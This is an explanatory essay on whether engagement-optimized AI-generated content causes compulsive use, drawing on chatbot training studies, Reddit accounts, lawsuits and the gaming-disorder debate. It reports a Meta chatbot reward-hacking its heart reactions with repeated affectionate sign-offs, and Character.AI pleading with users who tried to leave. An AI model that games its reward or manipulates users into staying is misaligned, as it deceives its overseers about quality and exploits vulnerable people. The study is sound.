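# Does engagement-optimized generated content produce compulsive use, and how would we know?

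## What the question asks

Engagement-optimized generated content is text, images or video that an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes for its users after a company has trained or tuned it to increase engagement. Engagement is measured use, such as minutes spent, messages sent, clicks or return visits. Social media companies have long ordered people's posts and videos to increase engagement. By 2023, at least one chatbot company was also optimizing the replies its software wrote for engagement, and some researchers now expect this to cause a new form of addiction.

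Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that revenue depends on how engaging the company's apps are and how well it makes money from that engagement. Forty US states have sued Meta, alleging that it encourages teenagers to spend excessive time on its apps, according to TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram*. In August 2026, Meta announced an agreement with 51 attorneys general in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), describing it as part of its efforts to support teens. These disputes concern feeds of mostly human-made posts, so they leave open what happens when software also makes the posts.

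### How a system learns from engagement

A short-video feed, such as TikTok or Instagram's Reels, selects from clips that already exist. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes one such feed. The system gathers videos that might interest the user, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 1,000. Further models predict how long the user would watch each video and whether they would like, share, comment on or hide it. The system then scores the top 200 and shows the highest-scoring videos first.

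*What Makes TikTok Tick*, a summary of a New York Times report on a TikTok document, gives a simplified formula for such a score. The formula multiplies each predicted action by a value, apparently the worth of that action to the company, and adds up the results:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(play time) × V(play time) + P(play) × V(play)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts for 1, a comment for 2 and each second of play for 0.1, and that we ignore the last term. A clip with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and 20 expected seconds of play scores 0.10 + 0.02 + 2.00 = 2.12. A clip with a 30% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a comment and 8 expected seconds scores 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.80 = 1.20. The feed ranks the first clip higher, although the user is three times as likely to like the second. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the values,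 which the company sets.

The system learns from what the user does next, because each response becomes data for later predictions. TikTok (2023) gives finishing a longer video as an example of a strong sign of interest. The system also relies heavily on implicit signals such as watch time, which users provide without pressing anything, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026). Meta credited ranking changes in the third quarter of 2026 with raising time on Reels by over 4%, according to Hutchinson's *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (2026). The gain came partly from richer watch-time signals and partly from ranking whole sequences of clips instead of judging each clip alone, as the older system did.

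A feed of this kind can only rank what somebody has already made. A companion chatbot, a program that plays a friend, mentor or fictional character, instead generates each reply for the user it is talking to. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Chai Research trained one to hold people's attention. The company started with a language model that it had trained further on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made the model bland. It then took past conversations and, in the simplest version, marked each chatbot reply as engaging if the user wrote back and as not engaging if the user stopped. A second, smaller model, called a reward model, learned to predict that mark. When a user sends a message, the chatbot drafts several replies (four in the first experiments), the reward model scores them,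 and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

The reward model selects one of four drafts, but the method still counts as generation because none of the drafts existed before the user wrote. It also leaves the underlying language model unchanged. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, changed the language model itself. Their signal was the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply, which only about 0.1% of replies receive. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained the chatbot to score well on it, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. When they optimized too strongly for hearts, it began repeating sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which collected hearts but didn't make the answers any better. Engineers use the term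 reward hacking for cases like this, where a model raises its score without improving what the score was meant to track.

Some products combine generation and selection. One is Vibes, a short-video feed of AI-generated clips that Meta launched in September 2025 and that Dorn (2025) tried out in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that AI-made content would add another layer to posts from friends and creators, and that recommendation systems would matter more as it grew. Because a recommendation system still selects which clips each person sees, such a feed is closer to TikTok than a chatbot that writes each line for one reader is.

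### From heavy use to addiction

People who worry about these products describe overuse with several words that have different meanings. Five hypothetical users may help show the differences.

Ruth watches three hours of furniture-restoration clips a day. She sleeps well, gets her work done and would include the three hours if she planned her week in advance. This is heavy use, a term that describes only quantity. Colin watches for twenty minutes a day, but he opens the app every morning at the bus stop without deciding to. This is a habit, a behavior set off by a cue. When his battery dies, he looks out of the window and does not much mind.

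Priya talks to a companion chatbot most evenings. She has fallen behind at college and sees less of her friends, and she would report both on a questionnaire. Surveys would call this problematic use, a broad term for use that goes with distress or impairment. Scientific American's *Is social media addictive?* reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics prefers a similar label, "problematic Internet use", because it considers it less stigmatizing than "addiction". The label doesn't specify the direction of cause. Using the chatbot may have led Priya to see less of her friends, or she may have turned to it after they drifted away.

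Tomasz has deleted the same chatbot four times, but he keeps reinstalling it. He has told himself to stop at midnight, yet he talks to it until three in the morning, and he knows this has led to lost sleep and a warning at work. This is compulsive use, meaning that the person cannot reliably limit the use and continues despite harm they recognize. Priya might meet neither condition, since she has never tried to cut down and may not blame the chatbot for anything.

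Joan behaves like Tomasz, but her behavior has lasted for years and pushed out most of the rest of her life. A clinician has concluded that it is a disorder in its own right, not a by-product of another condition such as depression. Calling her addicted means making that clinical claim. The World Health Organization makes the same type of claim about video games with its diagnosis of gaming disorder, though psychiatrists still argue over the criteria.

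Published definitions do not always follow these distinctions. EBSCO's *Social media addiction*, an encyclopedia entry, defines the condition as excessive and compulsive use with harmful consequences that users recognize, which describes Tomasz as well as Joan. For chatbots, *Brainrot* (2026) reports a proposed "Generative AI Addiction Syndrome", in which compulsive engagement leads to cognitive, emotional and social impairments. In a Scientific American interview, the pediatrician Jenny Radesky treats addictive use as the severe end of problematic use. A headline about the share of users who are "addicted" may therefore refer to people like Joan, Tomasz or Priya, and readers can check the questionnaire behind it to find out which.

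### Three claims in one

The warning that optimized generated content will hook people contains three claims:

1. Optimizing a system for engagement increases how much people use it.
2. The added use is compulsive.
3. Generation does this more than selection does.

Use can rise without becoming compulsive. A feed that gets better at finding restoration clips might add half an hour to Ruth's day, and she might be glad of it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl. Refilling it is probably a kindness if it held salad, but if it held potato chips, the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl alone, and a company can't tell from minutes of use alone whether users want more.

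Compulsive use can also grow while average use stays flat. An update might bore most users slightly but make a few use the product compulsively, so that the decreases and increases in use cancel out. The company could then truthfully report no change in engagement, even though those few users were worse off.

A separate question is whether generating content produces more compulsive use than selecting existing content. TikTok already draws on a vast stock of clips, and the best existing clip may come so close to what a user responds to that a generated one adds little. Generation might also add more minutes of use than selection without adding more compulsive use. Comparing a companion chatbot with a video feed makes this hard to test, because the chatbot also responds to what the user has just said. A fair test would keep the format and the optimized measure the same and vary only whether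 the items existed beforehand.

### Reading the evidence

Much of the research on these claims reports correlations. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures move together. Squaring it gives the variance explained, the share of the differences in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Han and colleagues compared ten versions of their chatbot and found a correlation of 0.95 between the reward model's scores and the change in hearts from real users. The square is about 0.90, so the scores accounted for about 90% of the differences between versions. A correlation of 0.1 is roughly a tenth as large but explains only 1% of the variance, because its square is 0.01. "Explained" is a statistical term here and does not imply causation.

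Effect sizes are often given in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome. Suppose people rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, with an average of 7 and an SD of 2, so roughly two thirds of them fall between 5 and 9. If a group that gives up an app averages 7.2, the effect is 0.2 divided by 2, or 0.1 SD. That would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile, which is a small shift if everyone makes it. But the average would be the same if one person in twenty improved by 2 SD and nobody else changed. An effect on compulsive use might well be concentrated in a few people like this.

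An effect can also be certain but small, because a company with billions of users can detect changes that no user would notice. TechSpot described a "sharp increase" in time on Instagram, but the figure it gave for Meta's largest Reels ranking update was a 0.15% rise in sessions.

The most common problem is self-selection, because people choose how much they use a product, and their reasons may also affect the outcome. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) cites research in which heavier chatbot use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence. Chatbots might make people lonely, lonely people might seek out chatbots, or something else, such as a bereavement, might lead to both loneliness and heavier use. Following the same people over time narrows the possible explanations a little. In a study of 11,876 children that Scientific American describes,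 a rise in a child's social media use predicted more signs of depression a year later, while depressive symptoms did not predict more use. Even so, some other change in the child's life could have caused both.

Random assignment deals with this. Chance decides who gets which version, so the groups start out alike on average in loneliness, age, free time and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. A later difference too large to be luck must come from the version. Technology companies constantly run such trials, which they call A/B tests. Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned Chai users to the chatbot with or without the reward model. With it, conversations were up to 70% longer and, in groups of at least 10,000 new users, retention was more than 30% higher. This is good evidence about how much people used that chatbot, but the trial did not measure whether they wanted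 the longer conversations.

That last gap comes from the choice between logged use and self-report. Logs record minutes and messages exactly, but they don't record intentions. Ruth's log and Tomasz's might look identical even though Tomasz meant to stop at midnight, which only he can report. But people misjudge their own use, and their answers, as Radesky told Scientific American, are subjective and not always reliable. Who is reporting also matters. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analyzed 334 Reddit entries by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive, and found symptoms that match those in the addiction literature. The entries are good evidence that some people feel this way, but they don't show how many, because people without the problem had no reason to post. A study of compulsive use needs both logs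 and self-reports from the same people, ideally with their intentions written down in advance.

### Three positions

*Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated* (Khraishi et al., 2025) argues that if companies that want engagement control systems able to tailor content to a person within seconds, those systems will drive compulsive consumption of a kind not seen before, a "digital heroin". Others think addiction is the wrong diagnosis. They include psychologists in Nautilus' *Social Media Is Not Heroin* (2023) and the reviewers of 12 studies described in Dolan's *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (2026), who found real bonds with chatbots but no convincing case for a distinct behavioral addiction. Kleinberg and colleagues see the problem as one of self-control, in which people consume more in the moment than they would choose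 on reflection, and platforms mistake what people consume for what they would choose.

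## The case that optimized generation will be addictive

Raad Khraishi and six colleagues made the boldest version of this case in *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, a position paper presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper argues for a policy and does not report an experiment. They predict that media generated in real time will harm mental health, young people's development and social stability. They ask governments to control such systems much like addictive substances, particularly for minors.

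The researcher Robert Mahari expresses a similar view in calmer language. In *Regulating Addictive AI with Robert Mahari*, an episode of the podcast Pondering AI, he worries about entertainment so engaging that it could damage some people's ability to relate to others. He thinks addiction requires both a recurring behavior and negative consequences, and he finds it relatively easy to see how generated content could produce the recurring behavior.

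In *Brainrot*, Ilias Chalkidis and Anders Søgaard argue that AI developers and researchers have neglected the danger. In a keyword search of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025, they found only 10 on cognitive or mental-health threats and just two on addiction. They suggest that dependence is harder to spot than a toxic sentence because it may only become visible over many conversations. Their count is a good measure of how little technical work exists, but it doesn't measure the size of the risk.

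### The argument

Khraishi and colleagues start from the feeds that people already use. In the conference talk on the paper, according to Brunelle (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025*, the speaker said that selecting among other people's uploads had already proved addictive. Generation would then strengthen the features that make those feeds work. The argument has four premises:

1. The feedback loop will shrink to seconds. A system will be able to show a clip, register the reaction and generate a different clip in response.
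2. The system will tailor what it makes to one person, whereas a human creator usually has to aim at an audience.
3. The supply will have no limit, because the system can keep making new items instead of ranking a finite stock.
4. Companies earn more when people stay longer, so they will use these abilities to increase engagement.

The conclusion is that people will consume such content compulsively, and on a scale that earlier media never reached.

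The premises support a prediction of heavier use, but predicting compulsive use requires one more step. Brunelle wrote that step down from the talk: "Addiction is an optimizer's shortcut to maximizing engagement."

An example with invented numbers shows how the shortcut would work. A company tests two updates on 100 people each. The first shows everyone slightly better clips and adds 3 minutes a day per person. The second adds nothing for 95 people but adds 80 minutes a day each for five people who had meant to go to bed. The second update adds an average of 4 minutes per person, so a system that optimizes for average minutes will keep it and discard the first, even if nobody at the company wants this outcome or knows about it.

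The example is coherent, but it assumes that updates of the second type exist and that an optimizer can find them as easily as it finds better clips. Much of the disagreement about digital heroin is over whether these assumptions are true.

### Support for the premises

The engineering behind the first premise is solid. Chatbots already answer within seconds, and according to Brunelle's notes, falling delays are making real-time generation feasible at scale. But feeds are already fast for viewers. One swipe brings the next clip, and by then the system has logged how long the last one held the viewer's attention. Generation instead shortens the days or weeks a human creator may take to notice what people like and make more of it.

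Khraishi and colleagues draw on clinical observations of social media addiction and neuroscientific studies of dopamine-driven feedback to argue that the faster loop could make people's use compulsive. Both kinds of evidence come from other settings, so this part of their argument relies on analogy. Scientists also disagree about what the dopamine findings imply.

The most vivid support for the tailoring argument comes from users. Shen and colleagues analyzed Reddit posts about addictive chatbot use and coined the phrase "AI Genie" for getting exactly what one wants with almost no effort. One person had built a chatbot version of a celebrity crush, which copied the star's way of speaking and later gained his voice. Another kept thinking about how to continue the countless stories they had started.

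In these accounts, however, the users did most of the tailoring by typing what they wanted. Khraishi and colleagues predict a system that infers from a person's reactions what will hold their attention and adjusts without a request. Inferred tailoring could be stronger, because it might pick up preferences that people wouldn't state or don't know they have. It could also be much weaker, because watch time is a poor substitute for a written request. At least one randomized trial of chatbots has reported a null result for personalization.

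Unlimited supply seems to add little by itself, because viewers already can't exhaust TikTok's existing stock of clips. Generation could matter where the existing stock is thin. One user in Shen and colleagues' data had wanted a sexual scenario so unusual that they believed nothing else could have supplied it. Another had failed to find what they wanted on pornography sites, though they allowed that they might have searched badly. These are only two reports, but they describe a situation in which a generator can offer something that a recommender cannot.

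The claim about incentives has the best support. Meta tells investors that its revenue depends on engagement, and Chai trained its chatbot to keep conversations going. Shen and colleagues report that Character.AI, a popular companion app, showed users who tried to delete their accounts a warning that they would lose "the love that we shared". One user called this manipulative and suspected that the company knew its app was addictive.

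But not every company earns more from each extra minute of use. A chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every reply, so its heaviest users may be its least profitable. It still wants them to renew, so it has a reason to build attachment even if it would prefer shorter conversations. *Brainrot* argues that AI companies have no apparent economic incentive to encourage disengagement. That seems too strong for subscription services, but it fits feeds funded by advertising.

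The analogy therefore depends on the claim that feeds of human-made posts already addict people. Even if that claim is true, Khraishi and colleagues still have to show that generating the content adds to the effect.

The comparison with heroin is also stronger than the policies require. As Brunelle reports, the speaker proposed a "Designated Addictive System" label for services whose primary function is to maximize engagement. Companies would have to submit a safety case before release and accept regular public audits afterward. Possible safeguards included switching off autoplay and infinite scroll, enforcing breaks, and limiting access for children and teenagers. The speaker compared such rules to those for cigarettes and alcohol, as well as to seat belts and the UK's sugar tax. A government could reasonably require breaks for a product that many people use a little too much without believing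 it resembles heroin. The speaker also called for benchmarks of addiction risk, and a regulator would need benchmarks like these to judge whether a safety case had succeeded.

### What users report

The most direct evidence that people use generated content compulsively comes from accounts by people who have tried to stop using chatbots. Shen and colleagues searched Reddit for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", and read 794 posts and comments from 14 forums. They kept the 334 in which people described a problem of their own. Of these, 197 mentioned symptoms, which the team compared with psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioral addiction.

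| Component | Meaning | Entries, out of 197 |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates thoughts and behavior | 109 |
| Conflict | It interferes with other tasks and normal functioning | 63 |
| Relapse | The person cannot cut down voluntarily | 45 |
| Withdrawal | Negative emotions arise when the person cannot do it | 38 |
| Mood modification | It produces a thrill or changes the person's mood | 28 |
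| Tolerance | The person needs more for the same effect | Not seen in its usual form |

Relapse most closely matches the first half of compulsive use, the inability to limit it. One person had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats and still could not stop. Another reinstalled a chatbot app in a doctor's waiting room, used it for the full 25 minutes, then felt guilty and sick and uninstalled it. A third, who reported all five components the team found, reopened the chatbots even when trying to return to old hobbies, reinstalled the app after every deletion, and said doing anything else made their chest hurt. If these descriptions are accurate, at least some people use chatbots compulsively.

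The 45 relapse entries make up 23% of those with symptoms. This may be an undercount, because people writing a post don't work through a checklist, and some who had failed to cut down may not have mentioned it. But the researchers searched for people who used the language of addiction, and even there most entries described preoccupation or interference without a failed attempt to stop. The 23% can't be converted into a rate for chatbot users in general.

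Tolerance, the need for a larger dose, is one of the features people associate with drugs, and it is missing here. Shen and colleagues found that some users spent more time with chatbots, but that users more often broadened what they did, opening parallel chats or turning to the chatbot for new kinds of support. The team suggests that tolerance might take this form with chatbots. That could be right, but people also find more uses for a tool as they learn what it can do. Unless we can tell the two apart, broader use is weak evidence of addiction.

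Some of the forums work as informal support groups. People there count their days without a chatbot as a "streak", and two described dreams in which they relapsed. Users rated a method of quitting in 79 entries. Simply breaking the habit, often by deleting the app, had helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Among people absorbed in role-play, a substitute such as writing stories, drawing, gaming or taking up a hobby had helped in 18 of 19 entries.

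These numbers are small, and people may be more willing to post about a success. Still, someone who can replace a chatbot with fan fiction may have had a strong appetite for stories, which the chatbot satisfied more easily than anything else did. That would be a real problem if they lost sleep or neglected coursework, but it fits poorly with the idea that the product creates the craving.

The other difficulty is establishing cause. People mentioned maladaptive daydreaming (fantasizing so much that it interferes with daily life) in 22 cases and loneliness in 23. One daydreamer said that the habit was long-standing and that Character.AI had made it far more intense. This person noticed the change as it happened and may well be right, but could not observe how the same year would have gone without the app.

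The accounts also don't isolate the effect of engagement optimization. One user who called generative AI "really addicting" wrote sexual stories with GPT-4 through its API, which has no feed, no notifications and no message pleading with users to stay when they try to leave. If that account is typical, generation can keep some people using it without the retention features of a companion app. That would support the claim that generated content is unusually absorbing, but weaken the claim that engagement optimization makes it so.

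Clinical evidence is thinner. The three people who classified the Reddit entries had backgrounds mainly in computer science, and Shen and colleagues recommend follow-up studies with experts. They also cite a 2025 study of teenagers' chatbot use by Namvarpour and colleagues, but it too relied on Reddit posts. A researcher writes in Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) that there is strong evidence that generative AI has addictive properties, but grants that the science is unsettled. The article's examples include emotional dependency on companions and the loss of real-world friends. Clinicians would need to examine people in such cases in person to check whether depression or another condition better explains the behavior.

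### The verdict and the TikTok investigation

People who expect generated content to be addictive can point to court and regulatory action in 2026 over claims that existing feeds are addictive. In March, a Los Angeles jury decided the case of a 20-year-old woman, identified in court as KGM, who said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta's and YouTube's negligence to be a substantial factor in causing her harm. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, Snapchat's parent company, had settled before the trial.

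The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to grant a new trial in June. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, and the appeals appear to still be pending. In October, Meta settled with the plaintiff in a second Los Angeles case during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. The settlement produced no finding about whether the product caused harm.

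On February 6, 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommender under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms (press release, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also found the app's time-management tools too easy to dismiss. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

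TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them, DW reported. The Commission has since widened the case with further preliminary findings, on the protection of minors in July and on "rabbit holes" in November (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). A rabbit hole is a run of similar videos, for example about sadness or body image, that the feed keeps extending because the user has watched others like them. A Commission official said the November action addressed a business model built primarily on engagement (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). None of these findings is final. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of global annual revenue.

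Neither case amounts to a scientific finding of addiction. American civil juries generally decide what is more likely than not, and this one had to decide whether careless design contributed substantially to one woman's harm. The jurors could do that without deciding whether her use met the criteria for a disorder, and they could not observe how KGM would have fared without Instagram. Even if their verdict is correct, it doesn't show how many other users the apps have harmed. Nor would the scientific question be settled if an appeals court overturned the verdict on a point of law.

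The Commission is asking yet another legal question. Isola explains that the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their systems diligently and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps against them. A platform could breach the duty to assess risks by failing to investigate one that later proved small. The Commission reviewed scientific research and interviewed experts on behavioral addiction, so its view deserves some weight. But the indicators it named come from usage logs, which don't record whether users had tried to stop.

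Both cases also concern selected content. Section 230, a US law from 1996, shields platforms from legal responsibility for what other people post, and KGM's lawyers focused instead on design features such as autoplay. Meta replied that she was addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. That defense might be harder to use for a clip that Meta's own software generated. That would change who is responsible but would give no reason to think the clip was harder to stop watching.

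### Which premises researchers can test

The link between optimization and use is the easiest to test, because companies can run A/B tests like Chai's. Researchers can test tailoring the same way, by switching personalization off for some users. They could test the speed of the loop by adding a delay before each reply.

Researchers can also test the starting claim about existing feeds by paying randomly chosen people to leave a platform for some weeks, then measuring whether they feel better and whether they use it less afterward. To test whether heavy use is compulsive, researchers can record how much people intend to use the platform, offer them a way to limit their use, and see who accepts it and who still uses the platform more than they intended.

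Supply is the hardest premise to isolate, because a researcher would need a platform's full catalog to find the best existing items and compare them with the generated ones.

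## The case against calling it addiction, and the dispute over gaming disorder

Critics of the word "addiction" mostly accept that some people are harmed by overusing games, feeds or chatbots. But they doubt that overuse is a distinct illness, and they suspect that current questionnaires fail to distinguish it from enthusiasm or depression. Researchers have debated this most thoroughly for video games, which are also the only one of the three with an official diagnosis. Gaming is therefore the best guide to what a diagnosis for chatbots would need.

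### Two definitions of disordered gaming

The World Health Organization (WHO) defines gaming disorder in the ICD-11, the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives three features:

1. The person has impaired control over gaming.
2. Gaming takes increasing priority, until it comes before other interests and daily activities.
3. The person keeps playing, or plays more, despite negative consequences.

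A diagnosis requires all three. The pattern must also cause significant impairment in an important area such as family, school or work, and must normally have been evident for at least 12 months. Clinicians can accept six months in severe cases, according to Musetti, Floros and colleagues in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (2025). They must also rule out other explanations, such as a manic episode or drug use. Frequent play alone isn't enough for a diagnosis. WHO's 194 member states adopted the ICD-11 in May 2019, to take effect on January 1, 2022, according to Donnelly in *World Health Organisation Officially Recognises ‘Gaming Addiction’ as an Illness*.

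The American Psychiatric Association has been more cautious. In 2013 it included "internet gaming disorder" in the DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, but only as a condition that needed more research. The association's *Gaming and Mental Health* (2026) confirms that the condition, like caffeine use disorder, still has that status in the current text.

Under the DSM-5 proposal, a person would have to meet at least five of nine criteria and suffer significant distress to be diagnosed. For *Internet Gaming Disorder* (2017), Przybylski, Weinstein and Murayama surveyed 10,009 adults aged 18 to 24 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany. The table lists the criteria and the share of respondents who reported each one.

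| Criterion | Meaning | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Thinks about past or future play; gaming dominates daily life | 8.7% |
| Withdrawal | Feels irritable, anxious or sad when unable to play | 5.2% |
| Tolerance | Needs to spend more and more time playing | 9.3% |
| Loss of control | Has tried to control play and failed | 12.0% |
| Continued use | Plays excessively despite knowing about the resulting problems | 6.3% |
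| Deception | Has misled family, therapists or others about the amount of play | 8.1% |
| Escape | Plays to escape or relieve a bad mood | 10.3% |
| Reduced interests | Has lost interest in earlier hobbies | 9.6% |
| Risked opportunities | Has endangered or lost a relationship, job or place in education | 3.9% |

The ICD-11 leaves out four of these criteria: withdrawal, tolerance, deception and escape. A student might think about a game in lectures, play more than he did last year, sulk when the server is down, play to forget a bad day and lie to his parents about how much he plays. He would meet five DSM-5 criteria. If the gaming also distressed him, he would qualify for the proposed American diagnosis without ever having tried to cut down. He wouldn't qualify under the ICD-11, because nothing suggests that his control is impaired.

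Compulsive use roughly matches two rows of the table, loss of control and continued use. At most 6.3% of these young adults reported both, and 0.7% met the full proposed diagnosis. Compulsive gaming might therefore be several times as common as gaming disorder, and a critic can reject the diagnosis without denying that many people struggle to stop.

### Criteria borrowed from drugs

In *Scholars' open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder*, Aarseth, Bean and colleagues (2017) asked WHO to drop its proposal before it became official. The 26 signatories included game researchers, psychologists and sociologists. They agreed that some gamers have serious problems but objected that researchers had taken the criteria too directly from substance use and gambling.

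The same symptom can mean different things in drug use and in gaming. Someone who thinks about heroin all day probably has a problem, but someone who thinks about a new game all day may just be excited about it. Przybylski and colleagues make the same point with a sports fan who can't concentrate at work because the team has reached the finals. Aarseth and colleagues add that playing to improve your mood, or lying to your parents about how long you've played, may be ordinary behavior among regular players. Such criteria would have low specificity, meaning they would pick up many people who don't have the condition.

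*Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Rumpf, Achab and colleagues, 2018) is the main clinical defense of the diagnosis, but it mostly leaves this objection to other commentators. The ICD-11 definition partly answers the objection by dropping the criteria that fit gaming worst. Musetti and colleagues describe an international panel of experts who rated how well each criterion separates healthy from problematic play. The panel reached agreement on every ICD-11 criterion except loss of interest in other activities.

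The borrowing continues in the ICD-11, though. Floros, one of the review's authors, had earlier pointed out with a colleague that its definitions of gaming disorder and gambling disorder are essentially identical. They found no clear justification for carrying over the gambling criteria, and no prior research to support doing so.

Defenders also appeal to brain scans. Rumpf and colleagues cite studies that link excessive gaming to reduced gray and white matter and to a deficiency in the dopamine system. Musetti and colleagues find that most available data show similarities with gambling and substance-use disorders, but they want more research on the mechanisms. A scan taken once can't show whether gaming caused these differences, because people whose brains already differed might be more drawn to games. But the review also reports that a difference in connectivity related to craving for games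 disappeared after successful treatment. That suggests the difference wasn't a fixed trait, though it could still have come from low mood that lifted at the same time.

### Enthusiasts and patients

van Rooij, Ferguson and colleagues (2018), in *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder*, took up the argument after ten published commentaries on the first letter, most of them in favor of the diagnosis. They were especially worried about highly engaged gamers, who look much like problem cases on a questionnaire but don't seem to suffer significant impairment. Studies have put this group at between 1.1% and 10.9% of gamers. If about 1% of gamers have a disorder, the enthusiasts could outnumber them ten to one.

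Defenders reply that the diagnosis already excludes enthusiasts because it requires impairment. This is convincing when a clinician can spend an hour asking about school, sleep and friends, but less so for surveys, which supply most of the evidence and infer impairment from a ticked box. Both sides could be right, because the critics are mainly objecting to the questionnaires and the defenders are mainly describing diagnosis by a clinician.

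Rumpf and colleagues give the most weight to evidence from people seeking treatment. In Germany, the number of specialized services for internet-related disorders, including gaming disorder, rose fourfold from 2008 to 2015. Demand related to gaming doubled in five years at Geneva University Hospitals, and a Hong Kong center recorded an increase of over 60% between 2015 and 2016. Many of the patients had trouble with emotional control, self-care, concentration or school attendance.

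These figures are strong evidence that some gamers and their families want help, but weaker evidence that a distinct disorder is spreading. The Geneva and Hong Kong numbers are unpublished, and the German count includes other kinds of internet use. Van Rooij and colleagues also warn that news coverage can persuade patients, or their parents, that they have a disorder. When a clinic opens a gaming service, some of the people referred to it would previously have been sent to a school counselor or not referred at all.

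Van Rooij and colleagues also question why gaming was singled out. They searched a psychology database for papers on various proposed addictions and found 149 on video games, 229 on food, 117 on sex, 65 on work, six on tanning and two on dancing. Of these, only gaming was up for inclusion in the ICD-11, and they saw no transparent comparison of the evidence to explain why. They think a general category of behavioral addiction would be easier to defend. That category could include chatbot use, but researchers would still have to show that using a chatbot can cause addiction.

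### Gaming as a way of coping

Aarseth and colleagues also suspect that many cases of problem gaming are responses to other problems. A depressed teenager may play until four in the morning to avoid thinking, and a clinician who concentrates on the game might miss the depression. Van Rooij and colleagues propose treating the depression or social anxiety first to see whether the gaming problem goes away. They question whether a new disorder is needed if existing treatments are enough.

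Rumpf and colleagues answer this objection with a comparison to alcohol. Some people who drink to dull depression or trauma become dependent on alcohol. Their dependence is now accepted as a disorder, but until 1980 the American manual treated substance-use disorders as secondary to other conditions. Sometimes the dependence also has to be treated first. Recovery from alcohol dependence has reduced symptoms of depression, and a gamer who no longer attends school or sleeps at night may be unable to benefit from therapy for anything else.

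Overlap with other illnesses does not rule out a diagnosis. National surveys suggest that nearly half of people with a substance-use disorder also have some form of mental illness, according to Regier (2026), in *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction*. If using something to cope ruled out addiction, it would rule out many cases of drug addiction too.

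But the comparison is partly circular. Researchers have independent evidence that alcohol produces dependence, including physical withdrawal, whereas the dispute is over whether gaming has any comparable power of its own. Musetti and colleagues describe a study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore, led by Ferguson, in which symptoms of problematic gaming fitted better as a consequence of mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) than as a separate condition. That result shouldn't carry too much weight, because Ferguson had signed both critical papers and a statistical model of survey answers can't establish cause by itself. A trial that randomly assigned patients to have either their depression or their gaming treated first would be more persuasive, but Rumpf and colleagues acknowledge that treatment studies of any kind are scarce.

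### Stigma, and laws that limit play

The stigma objection is about the effects of a diagnosis, so it could be correct even if gaming disorder exists. Aarseth and colleagues feared that an official label would alarm the parents of millions of healthy children, add to family conflict and encourage harsh treatment. They pointed to military-style "gaming-addiction camps", where there were reports of physical and psychological abuse and no evidence that the treatment works.

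Rumpf and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would rule out many accepted diagnoses. A diagnosis of binge eating disorder, for example, might stigmatize people who simply eat a lot, but leaving it out of the ICD-11 would harm patients with a dangerous condition. Without a diagnosis, they argue, insurers may refuse to pay for treatment and clinicians may not learn to provide it. Van Rooij and colleagues had already noted that bereaved people and victims of sexual assault get professional help without a diagnosis. Rumpf and colleagues answer that those services exist because sudden, threatening events call for quick support. That explains why those services exist, but it doesn't show that gaming clinics couldn't work similarly. The point about insurers is better because it gives a practical reason to have a diagnostic code, though it has no bearing on whether gaming is addictive.

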